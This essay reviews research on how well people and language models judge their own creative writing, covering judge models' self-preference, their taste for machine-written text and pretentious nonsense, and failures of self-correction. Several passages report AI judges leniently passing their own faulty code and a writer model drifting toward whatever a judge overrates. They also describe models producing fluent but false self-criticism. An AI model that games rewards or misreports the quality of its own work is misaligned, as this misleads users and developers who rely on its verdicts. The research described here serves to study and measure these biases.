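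The evidence doesn't support marking down one's own work as general advice, though doing so would probably have brought the circus creators, who overrated theirs, closer to the truth. The adults in Lebuda and colleagues' study placed themselves slightly too low on average, and the top quarter placed themselves 38 points too low. Some of that gap comes from luck, because a person who has unusually good ideas that day may land in the top quarter without belonging there. Even so, judging themselves more harshly would mostly have made those people less accurate. A writer needs to find out which way she errs before she corrects for it, for instance by writing down her verdicts and later comparing them with what readers say.

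### What self-compassion changes

Psychologists who study self-compassion think people can stop being hard on themselves and still see their faults, though self-critical writers often worry that they can't. Duke Today's *Self-Compassion May be More Important Than Self-Esteem in Dealing With Negative Events* (2007) describes self-compassion as being kind to oneself after a failure, seeing failure as a normal part of human life, and noticing painful feelings without getting lost in them. The psychologist Mark Leary says in the article that self-compassion changes how people relate to their self-evaluations rather than the evaluations themselves. A self-compassionate poet could think her third stanza is weak without also thinking she is a fraud.

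Darya Zabelina and Michael Robinson published the best-known experiment on self-compassion and creativity in 2010. They assigned 86 undergraduates at random to a self-compassion group or a control group. According to Zabelina (2012), *Being Nice to Yourself Increases Creativity*, the self-compassion group wrote about a bad experience from their past, listed ways other people go through similar things, wrote to themselves as they would to a friend in the same trouble, and tried to describe the event in a detached way. Everyone then took a version of the Torrance test, a standard test of creative thinking. In the control group, students prone to judging themselves harshly gave less original answers than the others, but in the self-compassion group their answers were as original as everyone else's.

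In Zabelina's article for general readers, the self-critical students overtook the less self-critical ones. According to the original paper's abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Is compassion the key to creativity?* (2011), they only caught up. Either way, the exercise seems to have removed a disadvantage that some students had, and the paper doesn't claim that it makes everybody more creative. The result needs repeating, because the study had 86 students across two groups and the effect was limited to the self-critical ones.

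Later work hasn't clearly done so. A 2018 online experiment tested several self-compassion exercises with over 400 people, who first recalled a time when they had procrastinated. Those who did the exercises wrote business proposals that were no more creative than the control group's, which scored highest, though not significantly. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the experiment used a different task and a different sort of bad memory, and reported no separate test of self-critical people.

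Other studies look for correlations. In one study of artists' achievements, summarised by the Center for Mindful Self-Compassion, artists with low or moderate self-compassion needed to be good at managing their emotions to achieve as much as others. The researchers suggest that self-compassion makes public judgement of an artist's work less upsetting. *Shared variance in creative self-beliefs* (Diana, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports questionnaire results from 127 creative teenagers and adults. Those with more self-compassion had more confidence in their creativity, but self-compassion didn't help predict that confidence once the researchers accounted for personality, especially openness to experience and conscientiousness.

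These studies all measured what people produced, achieved or believed about themselves, but none checked whether self-compassionate people judged their own work more accurately. The greater confidence that Diana and colleagues found, for example, could have made people's self-assessments either more or less accurate.

In the fourth of five studies reported in *Self-compassion and reactions to unpleasant self-relevant events* (2007), Leary and four colleagues had people rate videotapes of their own performance on a task, and had observers rate them too. People low in self-compassion rated their performances lower than the observers did. This is evidence that habitual harshness goes with a downward bias, as one would expect if harshness lowered people's ratings without making them more accurate. But the participants already differed in self-compassion, so the study can't show that becoming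 kinder to oneself would remove the bias. It also didn't measure whether people could tell their better performances from their worse ones, which a harsh judge might still do well.

Other studies in the same paper partly address the worry about losing sight of one's faults. Self-compassionate people were more willing to accept responsibility for bad events, and their good feelings about themselves didn't seem to depend on flattering illusions. But Leary and colleagues acknowledged that such people might examine themselves less deeply, and that self-compassion might make people complacent. The first possibility is more serious for a poet, because avoiding rereading the third stanza could make her feel much better about it.

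### Whether agreement is the right test of original work

Nearly all these studies treat agreement with other people as accuracy. That may be unfair to makers of original work, which departs from what judges have learned to value. The first person to see its merit, often the maker, will look mistaken for a while. The circus study gives this objection some support. According to CU Management, much of the creators' advantage over managers came from recognising value in the more novel acts, so experienced gatekeepers do sometimes miss the merit of original work.

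The way researchers define creativity also helps her. Von Thienen and colleagues rank creative achievement by the audience for whom the work is new and valuable. The lowest level, "mini-c", is work that is new and valuable only to its maker. The next levels are work that a particular audience values, such as family or friends, then work that an expert community values, and finally work that is new and valuable to humanity. A panel of songwriters can reasonably judge work at the third level. It has little authority over a lyric someone wrote for her sister's wedding, and it may be the wrong panel for a lyric that will change how people write songs.

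But some of the studies used standards that don't depend much on expert taste. Sun and colleagues' raters scored originality by how rarely other students gave the same answer, and the students still couldn't predict their scores. Sidi and colleagues' participants misjudged how many other people had had the same idea, which can be counted. If people could sense originality in their own work that conventional judges miss, it should have shown up in these results.

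In their study of song lyrics, Schiavio and colleagues compared the expert songwriters' ratings with those of a computer program that measures how far apart in meaning a lyric's words are, on the assumption that unusual combinations are more creative. The writers' ratings of their own lyrics agreed more with the program (.25) than with the experts (.13), so the writers may have noticed something about their word choices that the experts missed. But the experts' ratings agreed with the program even more (.44), so on this measure, at least, they were better than the writers at noticing unusual wording.

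The objection also depends on makers responding to something in the work when they disagree with judges. Often they seem to be responding to something else, such as how easily the ideas came or, for songwriters, how much they liked the tune. Being ahead of her time would not explain why a songwriter thinks better of her words when she enjoys the music she was given.

None of this proves that a particular poet is wrong when everyone else dislikes her poem. Averages over hundreds of people can't settle one case, and a few neglected writers turn out to have been right. The fairest standard for such work is how people judge it much later. Kozbelt used roughly this standard, since the public has had about two centuries to come to appreciate Beethoven. A poet who has to decide sooner can still predict, for example, that other poets will see the point of the third stanza before editors do, and test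 this by showing the poem to a few of each.

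## How accurately language models judge their own writing

Language models' early successes at self-assessment came on questions that have right answers. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models answer questions about trivia, arithmetic and other subjects, then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated, which means that of the answers they gave a 70% chance of being right, about 70% were right. The method doesn't work for the ferry poem, because a poem has no answer key. A model could estimate the chance that most readers will prefer one version of the third stanza to another, and researchers could check that estimate. But this would test how well the model predicts readers' taste, and a model can know many facts without being good at that.

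Suppose a model writes a poem about a ferry, gives it nine out of ten, and gives a person's poem on the same subject six. Its own poem may be better, and the model may have recognised that. The model may favour machine-written text whichever model produced it, or it may favour its own text even over other models' text. Or being told who wrote each poem may have changed its scores. Researchers have studied all four possibilities but often don't distinguish between them, partly because they use "self-preference" for more than one.

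### Picking the better of two texts

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether models can pick the better of two pieces of writing when neither contains an obvious mistake. Twenty models wrote five responses each to requests for writing such as poems, fairy tales, slogans and eulogies. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, inconsistent facts or failure to follow the request. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

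Fourteen general models and seven reward models served as judges. Reward models are specialised models that predict which answer people will prefer. Guessing would match the annotators' choices half the time.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| 14 general models, average | 53.9% |
| Best general model (Doubao-1.5-Pro), English | 68.7% |
| Seven reward models, average | 58.2% |
| Four reward models that only output a score | 52.7% |
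| Three reward models that write out reasoning first | about 65% |
| Best of those three (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B), English | 81.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason first, but only one of the three such models reached that figure, and only in English. Reasoning gave the general-purpose models no clear advantage. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, matched the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs.

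The paper also describes the general models' average as indistinguishable from chance, but some models did better than chance and others did worse. Doubao-1.5-Pro matched the annotators on 68.7% of 1,200 pairs, which luck could not explain. Luck could not easily explain o3's result either, which was only 42.0% on the Chinese pairs. In English, the 14 general models average about 65% on poems but about 32% on scripts. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models tended to prefer the scripts the annotators liked less. But the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so a few unusual pairs could have produced much of the contrast.

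The scores for reward models also call for a little caution, because two unrelated models have identical scores in all eight English genres, which looks like a copying error. No judge should be expected to reach 100%, since pairs could be included even when one of the three annotators disagreed, and the annotators had learned to apply a scoring guide, as in the large writing exams that Elbow distrusts. Ordinary readers might agree with the models more or less often than these annotators did.

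The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses judges from roughly the same period. It has 2,205 pairs of answers to everyday requests in seven languages, with people's preferences on five criteria and their reasons. The most accurate of its twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict as people 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict for each criterion, without reading the answers, would have scored 66.0%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini, which scored far higher than this baseline on a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones (49 against 28 out of 100).

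Mikhailov and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their verdicts. The explanations often supported the verdicts well, even when people disagreed with those verdicts, and asking for explanations did not consistently improve agreement. So if a model gives a clear explanation of why the ferry poem works, its clarity is not much evidence that readers will think the poem works.

### A taste for machine-written text

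A judge could do poorly on these tests without favouring any writer. To test whether judges favour text written by models, researchers need texts by both people and models, and human readers who rate them without knowing which is which.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more in response to other prompts from the same forum. Then 115 volunteers and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who had written each one.

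| Quality | Readers: people's stories | Readers: models' stories | Judge: people's stories | Judge: models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers rated the two sets of stories similarly. Their ratings differed by more than chance would easily produce only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and both differences favoured the models. The judge favoured the models' stories on all eleven qualities, and its gap for novelty was nearly five times the readers'. The two gaps for creativity were about the same size, but the judge gave people's stories 4.90 out of 5, which left no room for a larger gap.

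Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, so the preference is for machine-written text in general. Some of it may be justified, because the readers also leaned towards the models' stories on ten of the eleven qualities, and with only about two ratings per story the study could easily have missed small real differences. Translation may also have affected the readers' ratings. Most of the readers were Italian and could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro's translation may have made the people's stories sound more like a machine's.

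The judge also distinguished poorly between stories, which is harder to excuse. It gave all 100 machine-written stories a 5 for creativity, though they came from five different models. Its scores for people's stories varied, but followed the readers' scores only loosely. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on order, was .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. A perfect match would be 1, though the readers' ratings were too few and too noisy for any judge to come close to that.

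Other evidence for a general taste comes from shorter, more practical texts. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose an item based on the descriptions. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed their counts in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. That gap is far too large to be noise, but product descriptions are meant to sell, so the result may not apply to poems.

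It is less clear what kind of writing the models rate highly. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly extravagant versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rate them out of 10 for literary quality. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, the models consistently rated nonsense above plain prose, even with their reasoning features on. One high-scoring phrase included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' rating of it.

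An earlier study, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), had models rate the depth of sentences such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity". Both experiments suggest that models rate writing more highly when it contains words common in admired writing, whether or not the words make sense together. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in Heilig's research, told AFP that people may not be very different. He has a point, since many bad poems have impressed some readers with words like "void". To find out how much worse the models are, researchers would need to have readers rate the same phrases.

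### The judge's own text

A model that prefers its own poem to another model's may be right. Researchers call such a preference warranted, but they can identify one only if they have a way to tell which text is better.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and explain their answers. Each model then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer to another model's 73% of the time, while its answer was correct 66% of the time. Most of its preference for itself was therefore warranted, but it still overrated itself by about seven percentage points. The weaker models underrated themselves.

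Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' mistakes on their own work with their mistakes on other models' work. They gave twelve judges a list of yes-or-no criteria for each output, such as "no commas", or whether a piece of code passed a particular test. A computer could check the right verdict. For every judge they then calculated

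ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

If a judge wrongly passes 30 of every 100 failures in its own work and 20 of every 100 in other models' work, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with its own and other models' work has a ratio of 1.

On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. On simple instructions, such as the one about commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were reliably above it. The researchers also tested the judges on criteria for medical conversations, some of them about tone, using the majority vote of five models as the standard. On these criteria, six judges were easier on themselves than on others and four were harder on themselves, including Llama 4 Maverick, which had a ratio of 0.71.

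GPT-5's ratio of 20 need not mean favouritism. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, right 97% of the time, and it wrongly passed so few of other models' failures that even a modest number of its own would produce a large ratio. Its own failures are also the ones it was most likely to miss. If it wrote faulty code because of a mistaken assumption about the task, the same assumption would make the code look correct when it judged it. GPT-5 would then miss its own faults without favouring itself, like the poet with no ear for rhythm. The result is just as bad for someone who relies on the verdict.

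Żatuchin reanalysed the choices between product, paper and film descriptions to test whether models favoured their own writing over other models'. The same five models had written and judged the descriptions, so he could compare how often each judge chose its own model's description over a person's with how often judges chose other models' descriptions over a person's. Every model appears equally often as writer and as judge in this comparison, so the result isn't affected by some models writing more attractive descriptions or favouring machine-written ones more in general.

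| | Judge's own model wrote it | Another model wrote it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Together the three sets give an advantage of 1.9 points. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges to the writers in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them produced an advantage at least as large. The study would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could well have missed one of three or less. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin acknowledges an interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute his numbers from public counts.

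These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, and Mahbub and Feng's experiments help to explain why. When they replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong, so part of the preference depended on wording. They then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The preference grew, apparently because the judge now favoured the answer it agreed with, which suggests that style was not the only cause. A judge has much less to agree or disagree with when it compares two descriptions of the same kettle than when it compares two programs or two answers to a question.

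A poem has no correct answer, but a model may have learned that a stanza should explain its own image. If so, it will write a flat stanza like the third one in the ferry poem, and then approve of it. If other models have learned the same rule, they will write similar stanzas and approve of each other's, so the first model won't appear to prefer its own poems.

Direct evidence on writing is thin and mixed. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, judges were paired with writers from their own model family, and in nine of twelve pairings the judge favoured its family's text more than people and unrelated judges did. This preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, the criteria closest to literary taste. But in a study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, 20 judges compared pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other model's.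 A user who wants an opinion on a model's poem can't assume that the model that wrote it will be biased towards it, or that a different company's model won't be.

### Why familiar text might score well

A preference for machine-written text and a preference for one's own could have the same cause. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it reads, just as it does when it writes. Perplexity sums up how surprising a text is to the model. If the text has N pieces and the model gave the pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

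perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Perplexity is 10 if the model gave every piece of the text a probability of one in ten, and 2 if it gave every piece a probability of one in two. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it mostly chose pieces to which it gave a high probability. The text will also have fairly low perplexity for other models that learned from similar data. According to Żatuchin, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges score low-perplexity text higher whoever wrote it, so favouring one's own text may be a special case of favouring familiar text.

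If models judging writing favor text they find predictable, they will have trouble with good fiction. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories, including some from *The New Yorker*. For each sentence, Sui measured how surprising the author's version was to the model, compared with the sentence the model would have written instead. The authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. Some of that gap is inevitable, because models tend to choose words they rate as likely, but it remained on measures designed to correct for this. The gap was wider for *New Yorker* stories than for stories from writing workshops, and wider for models trained further to follow instructions than for the same models without that training.

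Sui also found that less predictable writing tended to have higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extreme. In Tutone and colleagues' study, however, readers slightly preferred more predictable stories. A perplexity score doesn't show whether writing is unpredictable on purpose, as it may be in a *New Yorker* story, or because a sentence has gone wrong, as it may be in a Reddit post. The judge in Tutone's study favoured predictability more than the readers did, and tended to rate more predictable stories as more original, even though original writing is normally understood to be less predictable.

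Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Heilig's phrases about eschatons and cryptographic hashes are probably each very surprising, yet they scored well. Perhaps models respond to easy flow in ordinary prose and to some prestigious vocabulary in prose styled as literary. Someone could test this guess by measuring the perplexity of Heilig's phrases and comparing it with their scores.

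### Labels and conversations

In the studies so far, the judges saw only the texts. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, also showed some judges an author's name with each text. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine ways. GPT-4 rewrote the incident in thirty of the same styles, such as Cockney, science fiction and a sonnet. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched each style. Some saw no names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

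| | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both people and models were less likely to choose a version labelled as AI-written. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. The labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" had a similar effect on the models, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

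The labels affected how the models judged a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The translation of Queneau avoids it, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when told its source and 64% of the time when the label credited it to a person. One of them praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under the false label. There were only about 35 choices in each group, but a reader can check for the letter "e", and the label evidently overrode that check in the models' judgements.

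The top row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that models generally prefer machine-written text. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version about half the time, less often than people did. The task may explain this, since Haverals and Martin asked which version fitted a style, not which was better. Queneau's book may also have been in the models' training data, which would make his versions familiar to them too.

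Models could have picked up their attitude to AI writing from people. Salgaro, Rebora and Rospocher note that audiences often find AI-generated works less authentic or moving than human ones, and models learn from what people write about such works. But that doesn't explain why the models reacted more strongly than the people did.

Markers in the text of a conversation show which parts came from the user and which from the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in the user's part of a new conversation or in the model's own part, as something it had already done. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own part.

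The models were more lenient toward bad work. When they rated code in a fresh conversation, a correct piece got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single message. Because the models mainly raised the ratings of faulty code, they became somewhat worse at telling it from correct code, as well as more biased. Allowing them more reasoning didn't reliably help.

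A shared misunderstanding may explain GPT-5's ratio of 20, but it can't explain this effect, because the same model judged the code in both cases and would have brought the same misunderstanding to the fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people defending a decision because they made it. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model's code appeared in the judge's part of the conversation, so something about the code itself must have mattered as well as its position.

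Differences between the two studies could explain why models were prejudiced against AI work in one and lenient toward their own work in the other. Haverals and Martin changed what a sentence said about the author, while Khullar and colleagues got their main result by changing where the work appeared in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues told models "you wrote this", the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. They compared that statement mainly with "another model wrote this" and with no statement, so a general prejudice against AI work would hardly have shown up. Whether code is dangerous is also partly a matter of fact, so a label is less likely to sway that judgement than a judgement of what sounds properly Cockney.

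Both effects could therefore occur in the same model. If a user asks "Is it good?" straight after the model has written the ferry poem, the poem is in the model's part of the conversation, and the model may judge it too kindly. If the user pastes the poem into a new conversation and mentions that an AI wrote it, the model may judge it too harshly. Most of Khullar and colleagues' tests concerned code and the use of software tools, so the claim that a model would be too kind to its own poem is a prediction. An experiment could test both effects by putting the same poem in each position, with and without each label. The outcome isn't certain, because Żatuchin also cites work by Chae and colleagues in which a "self" label alone did change judges' scores.

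Until somebody does that, the sensible course is to paste the poem into a new conversation without saying who wrote it. This avoids both effects, but not any bias the model has toward machine-written text, because that bias can operate even when the model isn't told who the author is.

### Training a writer on a judge's taste

A user can ignore a judge model's bad verdict, but when the judge supplies the reward in training, even its bad verdicts shape the writing model. The writing model produces several drafts, the judge scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Only the drafts' scores relative to one another matter.

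Suppose a model writes two poems about a ferry, and readers would give the plain one a 7 and the ornate one a 5. A judge that adds two points to everything scores them 9 and 7, so training still moves the model towards the plain poem. If the judge instead adds a point for every mention of blood, neon or the void, and the ornate poem has four while the plain one has none, the ornate poem gets a 9 and the plain one a 7. Training then moves the model towards the ornate poem. Its next drafts will mention these things more often, and the drafts that mention them most will again score highest, so the reward keeps rising while readers like the poems less.

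Llama 3.3 gave every machine-written story a 5 for creativity. If a judge gives all of a model's drafts the same score, the model can't learn from those scores which draft is better. When training uses several criteria at once, only the criteria on which the drafts' scores differ would then affect what the model learns. Length might be one of them, because ten of the twelve judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark favoured longer answers more often than people did.

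Heilig suspects that tastes like this pass from one model to the next as companies use models to judge each other's work. He found the same taste for nonsense in successive versions of GPT, which fits this, though each version could also have learned it separately from similar data. Tutone and colleagues warn of a loop in which models train on other models' verdicts and write more and more alike, but they didn't train a model to test this. Sui's finding that further training makes models' stories more predictable is consistent with such a loop, but that training usually relies on people's preferences too, and people may also reward safe prose.

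Adding more judges helps only with the errors they don't share. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the majority vote of five models from different families reduced the judges' leniency towards their own work but didn't remove it. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, the majority vote of the five best judges agreed with people no more often than the best single judge did. A company that trains a model to write using one model's scores, then checks the results with another company's model, may get a reassuring answer that readers wouldn't give, because the two judges may share the same tastes.

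Patching a particular failure may not help much. After Heilig published early results in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If he is right, the model would do better on those phrases but could react to new ones as it did before.

Judges that learn from human verdicts on writing are more promising, and the reward model that matched annotators on 81.8% of English pairs is fairly small. But it chose wrongly in nearly one pair in five, and a writing model trained on its scores will drift towards whatever it overrates. Ying and colleagues also measured its accuracy on drafts that had not been optimized to score well with it. That figure may no longer apply as training changes the drafts, so developers would have to keep asking readers to compare new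 ones without telling them which model wrote which.

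## What repeated self-criticism adds

When a poet rejudges a poem because she suspects she was too kind to it, or a user asks a model "Are you sure?" about its verdict, the second verdict comes from the same judge as the first. It may therefore be wrong too, and so may a third verdict on the second. Philosophers call such a series a regress, because each step needs the same support as the one before.

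Suppose the poet decides that her third stanza is weak. She then wonders whether she is only tired, then suspects that she is blaming tiredness to avoid cutting the stanza, and then suspects that she likes doubting herself because it feels honest. Any of these thoughts could be true, and she could keep adding more. But she stopped looking at the stanza after the first thought, so she has learned nothing more about it from the later ones.

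The regress doesn't show that her first verdict was wrong, and she doesn't have to reach its end before trusting anything. People add up a bill twice and then pay it, though the second sum could be wrong too. Another round of self-criticism is worthwhile if it adds something the earlier rounds lacked.

### The argument from performed self-criticism

A sceptic can argue that, with a language model, another round brings in nothing:

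1. Any verdict a model gives on its own work may be wrong, and so may its verdict on that verdict.
2. Training can teach a model to produce convincing self-criticism at every level.
3. Self-criticism can be just as fluent and convincing when it is false.
4. A reader has nothing to go on except how convincing the self-criticism is.
5. So a further round of self-doubt is not by itself evidence that the model is accurate or honest.

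Developers can train models to criticise, and *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a two-stage method. The first stage rewards a critic directly for telling good answers from bad ones, and the second rewards it for helpful feedback while preserving that ability. There is some reason to believe a critic trained this way. But if people reward whatever sounds candid, a model could learn to write "On reflection, I was too generous to the third stanza" with equal fluency about every poem, even those whose third stanza is the best. Mikhailov and colleagues' judge models similarly gave well-supported explanations for verdicts that people disagreed with.

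The argument also applies to people. A writer in a workshop may learn that the others like her more when she criticizes her own work. Collingwood would add that whatever makes her a bad judge of her poem can also distort her second thoughts about it.

The fourth premise fails when a criticism names a fault that somebody else can check. If the poet says, "The third stanza repeats the image from the second," her friend can read both stanzas. The regress ends there because he no longer depends on her word, whether she spoke out of honesty, habit or a wish to seem modest. If she says, "I worry that the whole poem is somehow false," she hasn't named anything he can check.

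Confirming a fault supports only that one criticism. The friend still has to decide whether the repetition harms the poem, and the poet may have admitted a small fault to distract from a larger one. Similarly, a model's correct report of a missing comma doesn't show that it would also report a flat stanza.

### What a second look can catch

How much another round of criticism helps depends mainly on whether the new critic misses the same faults as the old one. Suppose 100 drafts each have one serious flaw, and a critic can't see the flaw in 20 of them, perhaps because she has no ear for rhythm. In each round, she catches 75% of the remaining flaws that she can see. She catches 60 in the first round and 15 in the second, for a total of 75. A third round brings the total to 78.75 on average, and further rounds can never bring it above 80.

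Now suppose that a different critic reads the drafts in each round. Each catches 60% of the flaws, as the first critic did in her first round, but which flaws one critic misses doesn't affect which flaws the next one misses. Together they catch 60% of the flaws after one round, 84% after two and 93.6% after three.

Critics also find fault with good work. Suppose another 100 drafts are sound, and each round wrongly flags 20% of them at random. After two rounds, 36 have been flagged at least once, because 80% of 80%, or 64%, are passed both times. After three rounds, nearly half have been flagged.

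| Rounds | Flawed drafts caught: same critic | Flawed drafts caught: independent critics | Sound drafts flagged | Flawed share of unflagged drafts: same critic | Flawed share of unflagged drafts: independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 75 | 84 | 36 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.75 | 93.6 | 48.8 | 29% | 11% |

The last two columns give the chance that a surviving draft is flawed. That chance falls from one in two to about one in nine if the draft survives three independent critics. If it survives the same critic three times, the chance is still 29%, slightly higher than after two rounds. Before her third reading, 20 of the 25 remaining flawed drafts have flaws she can't see, so that reading removes a larger share of the sound drafts than of the flawed ones.

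A critic who dislikes the same 20 sound drafts every time would do less damage, but she still wouldn't find the other 20 flaws. The drafts' owner could also act only on complaints that two independent critics both make. That would cut the number of false alarms from 36 to 4, but it would also cut the number of flaws caught from 84 to 36.

### Models correcting their own mistakes

By 2024, researchers had published many schemes in which a model criticises its answer and then revises it. That year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, reviewed them and found no reliable evidence that models could correct their mistakes in general tasks when simply prompted for feedback on their own work. Some apparent successes had relied on the correct answers, which a user wouldn't have, or had started from needlessly poor first attempts. Self-correction did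 work when a model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or when developers had trained it extensively to do it.

People who hope for self-correction usually assume that judging is easier than making. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, using three sizes of an older model, FLAN-T5. Each wrote sentences that had to include certain words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then judged whether its sentences had used them all correctly. The smallest model wrote good sentences 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time. The largest scored 60% and 66%.

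These figures can mislead, because if only 27% of the smallest model's sentences were good, a critic that rejected every sentence without reading it would have been right 73% of the time. Only the largest model judged better than a critic that always gave the same answer. Self-evaluation still had some value in that research. When Pang and colleagues used models' scores for their own answers as the reward in training, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

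In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models and people answer a set of questions, then showed them an earlier answer, which they could revise. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, five models gained almost nothing from revising their own answers, while people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. In a second task, the models and people read film reviews and guessed each reviewer's rating out of ten. All five models got worse when they revised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average squared error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while people's fell from 2.43 to 2.00.

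The people started with larger errors and ended about level with the models, so part of their advantage was having more room to improve. The instructions also required agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. A more neutral instruction reduced the harm to the models' ratings but didn't remove it. The five main models date from 2024 and early 2025, though the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

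On the mathematical questions, the models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. When they rated film reviews, a task closer to judging a poem, the ratio was only between 0.9 and 1.6, so they were poor at identifying which answers needed changing. In further tests of up to five rounds, nearly all the gains stopped after the first revision.

A little outside information did help. When Tao and colleagues told the models only whether each mathematical answer was right or wrong, GPT-4o scored 86.5%, compared with 79.1% when it revised unaided. The weaker models gained mostly by keeping their right answers. When told an answer was wrong, they picked the right one less often than they would have by guessing at random among the other options.

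*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that give models feedback in words, identifies circularity as the main difficulty of self-critique. If a mistake comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback can't fill that gap. But if the model has the knowledge and fails to use it, a prompt to recheck its work could help.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two causes by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. If a model corrects 60 of 100 mistakes in the user's message but only 21 in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that had not been given additional training to reason at length before answering. Because the mistake is the same in both places, the blind spot depends on where the text appears in the conversation, as does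 the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

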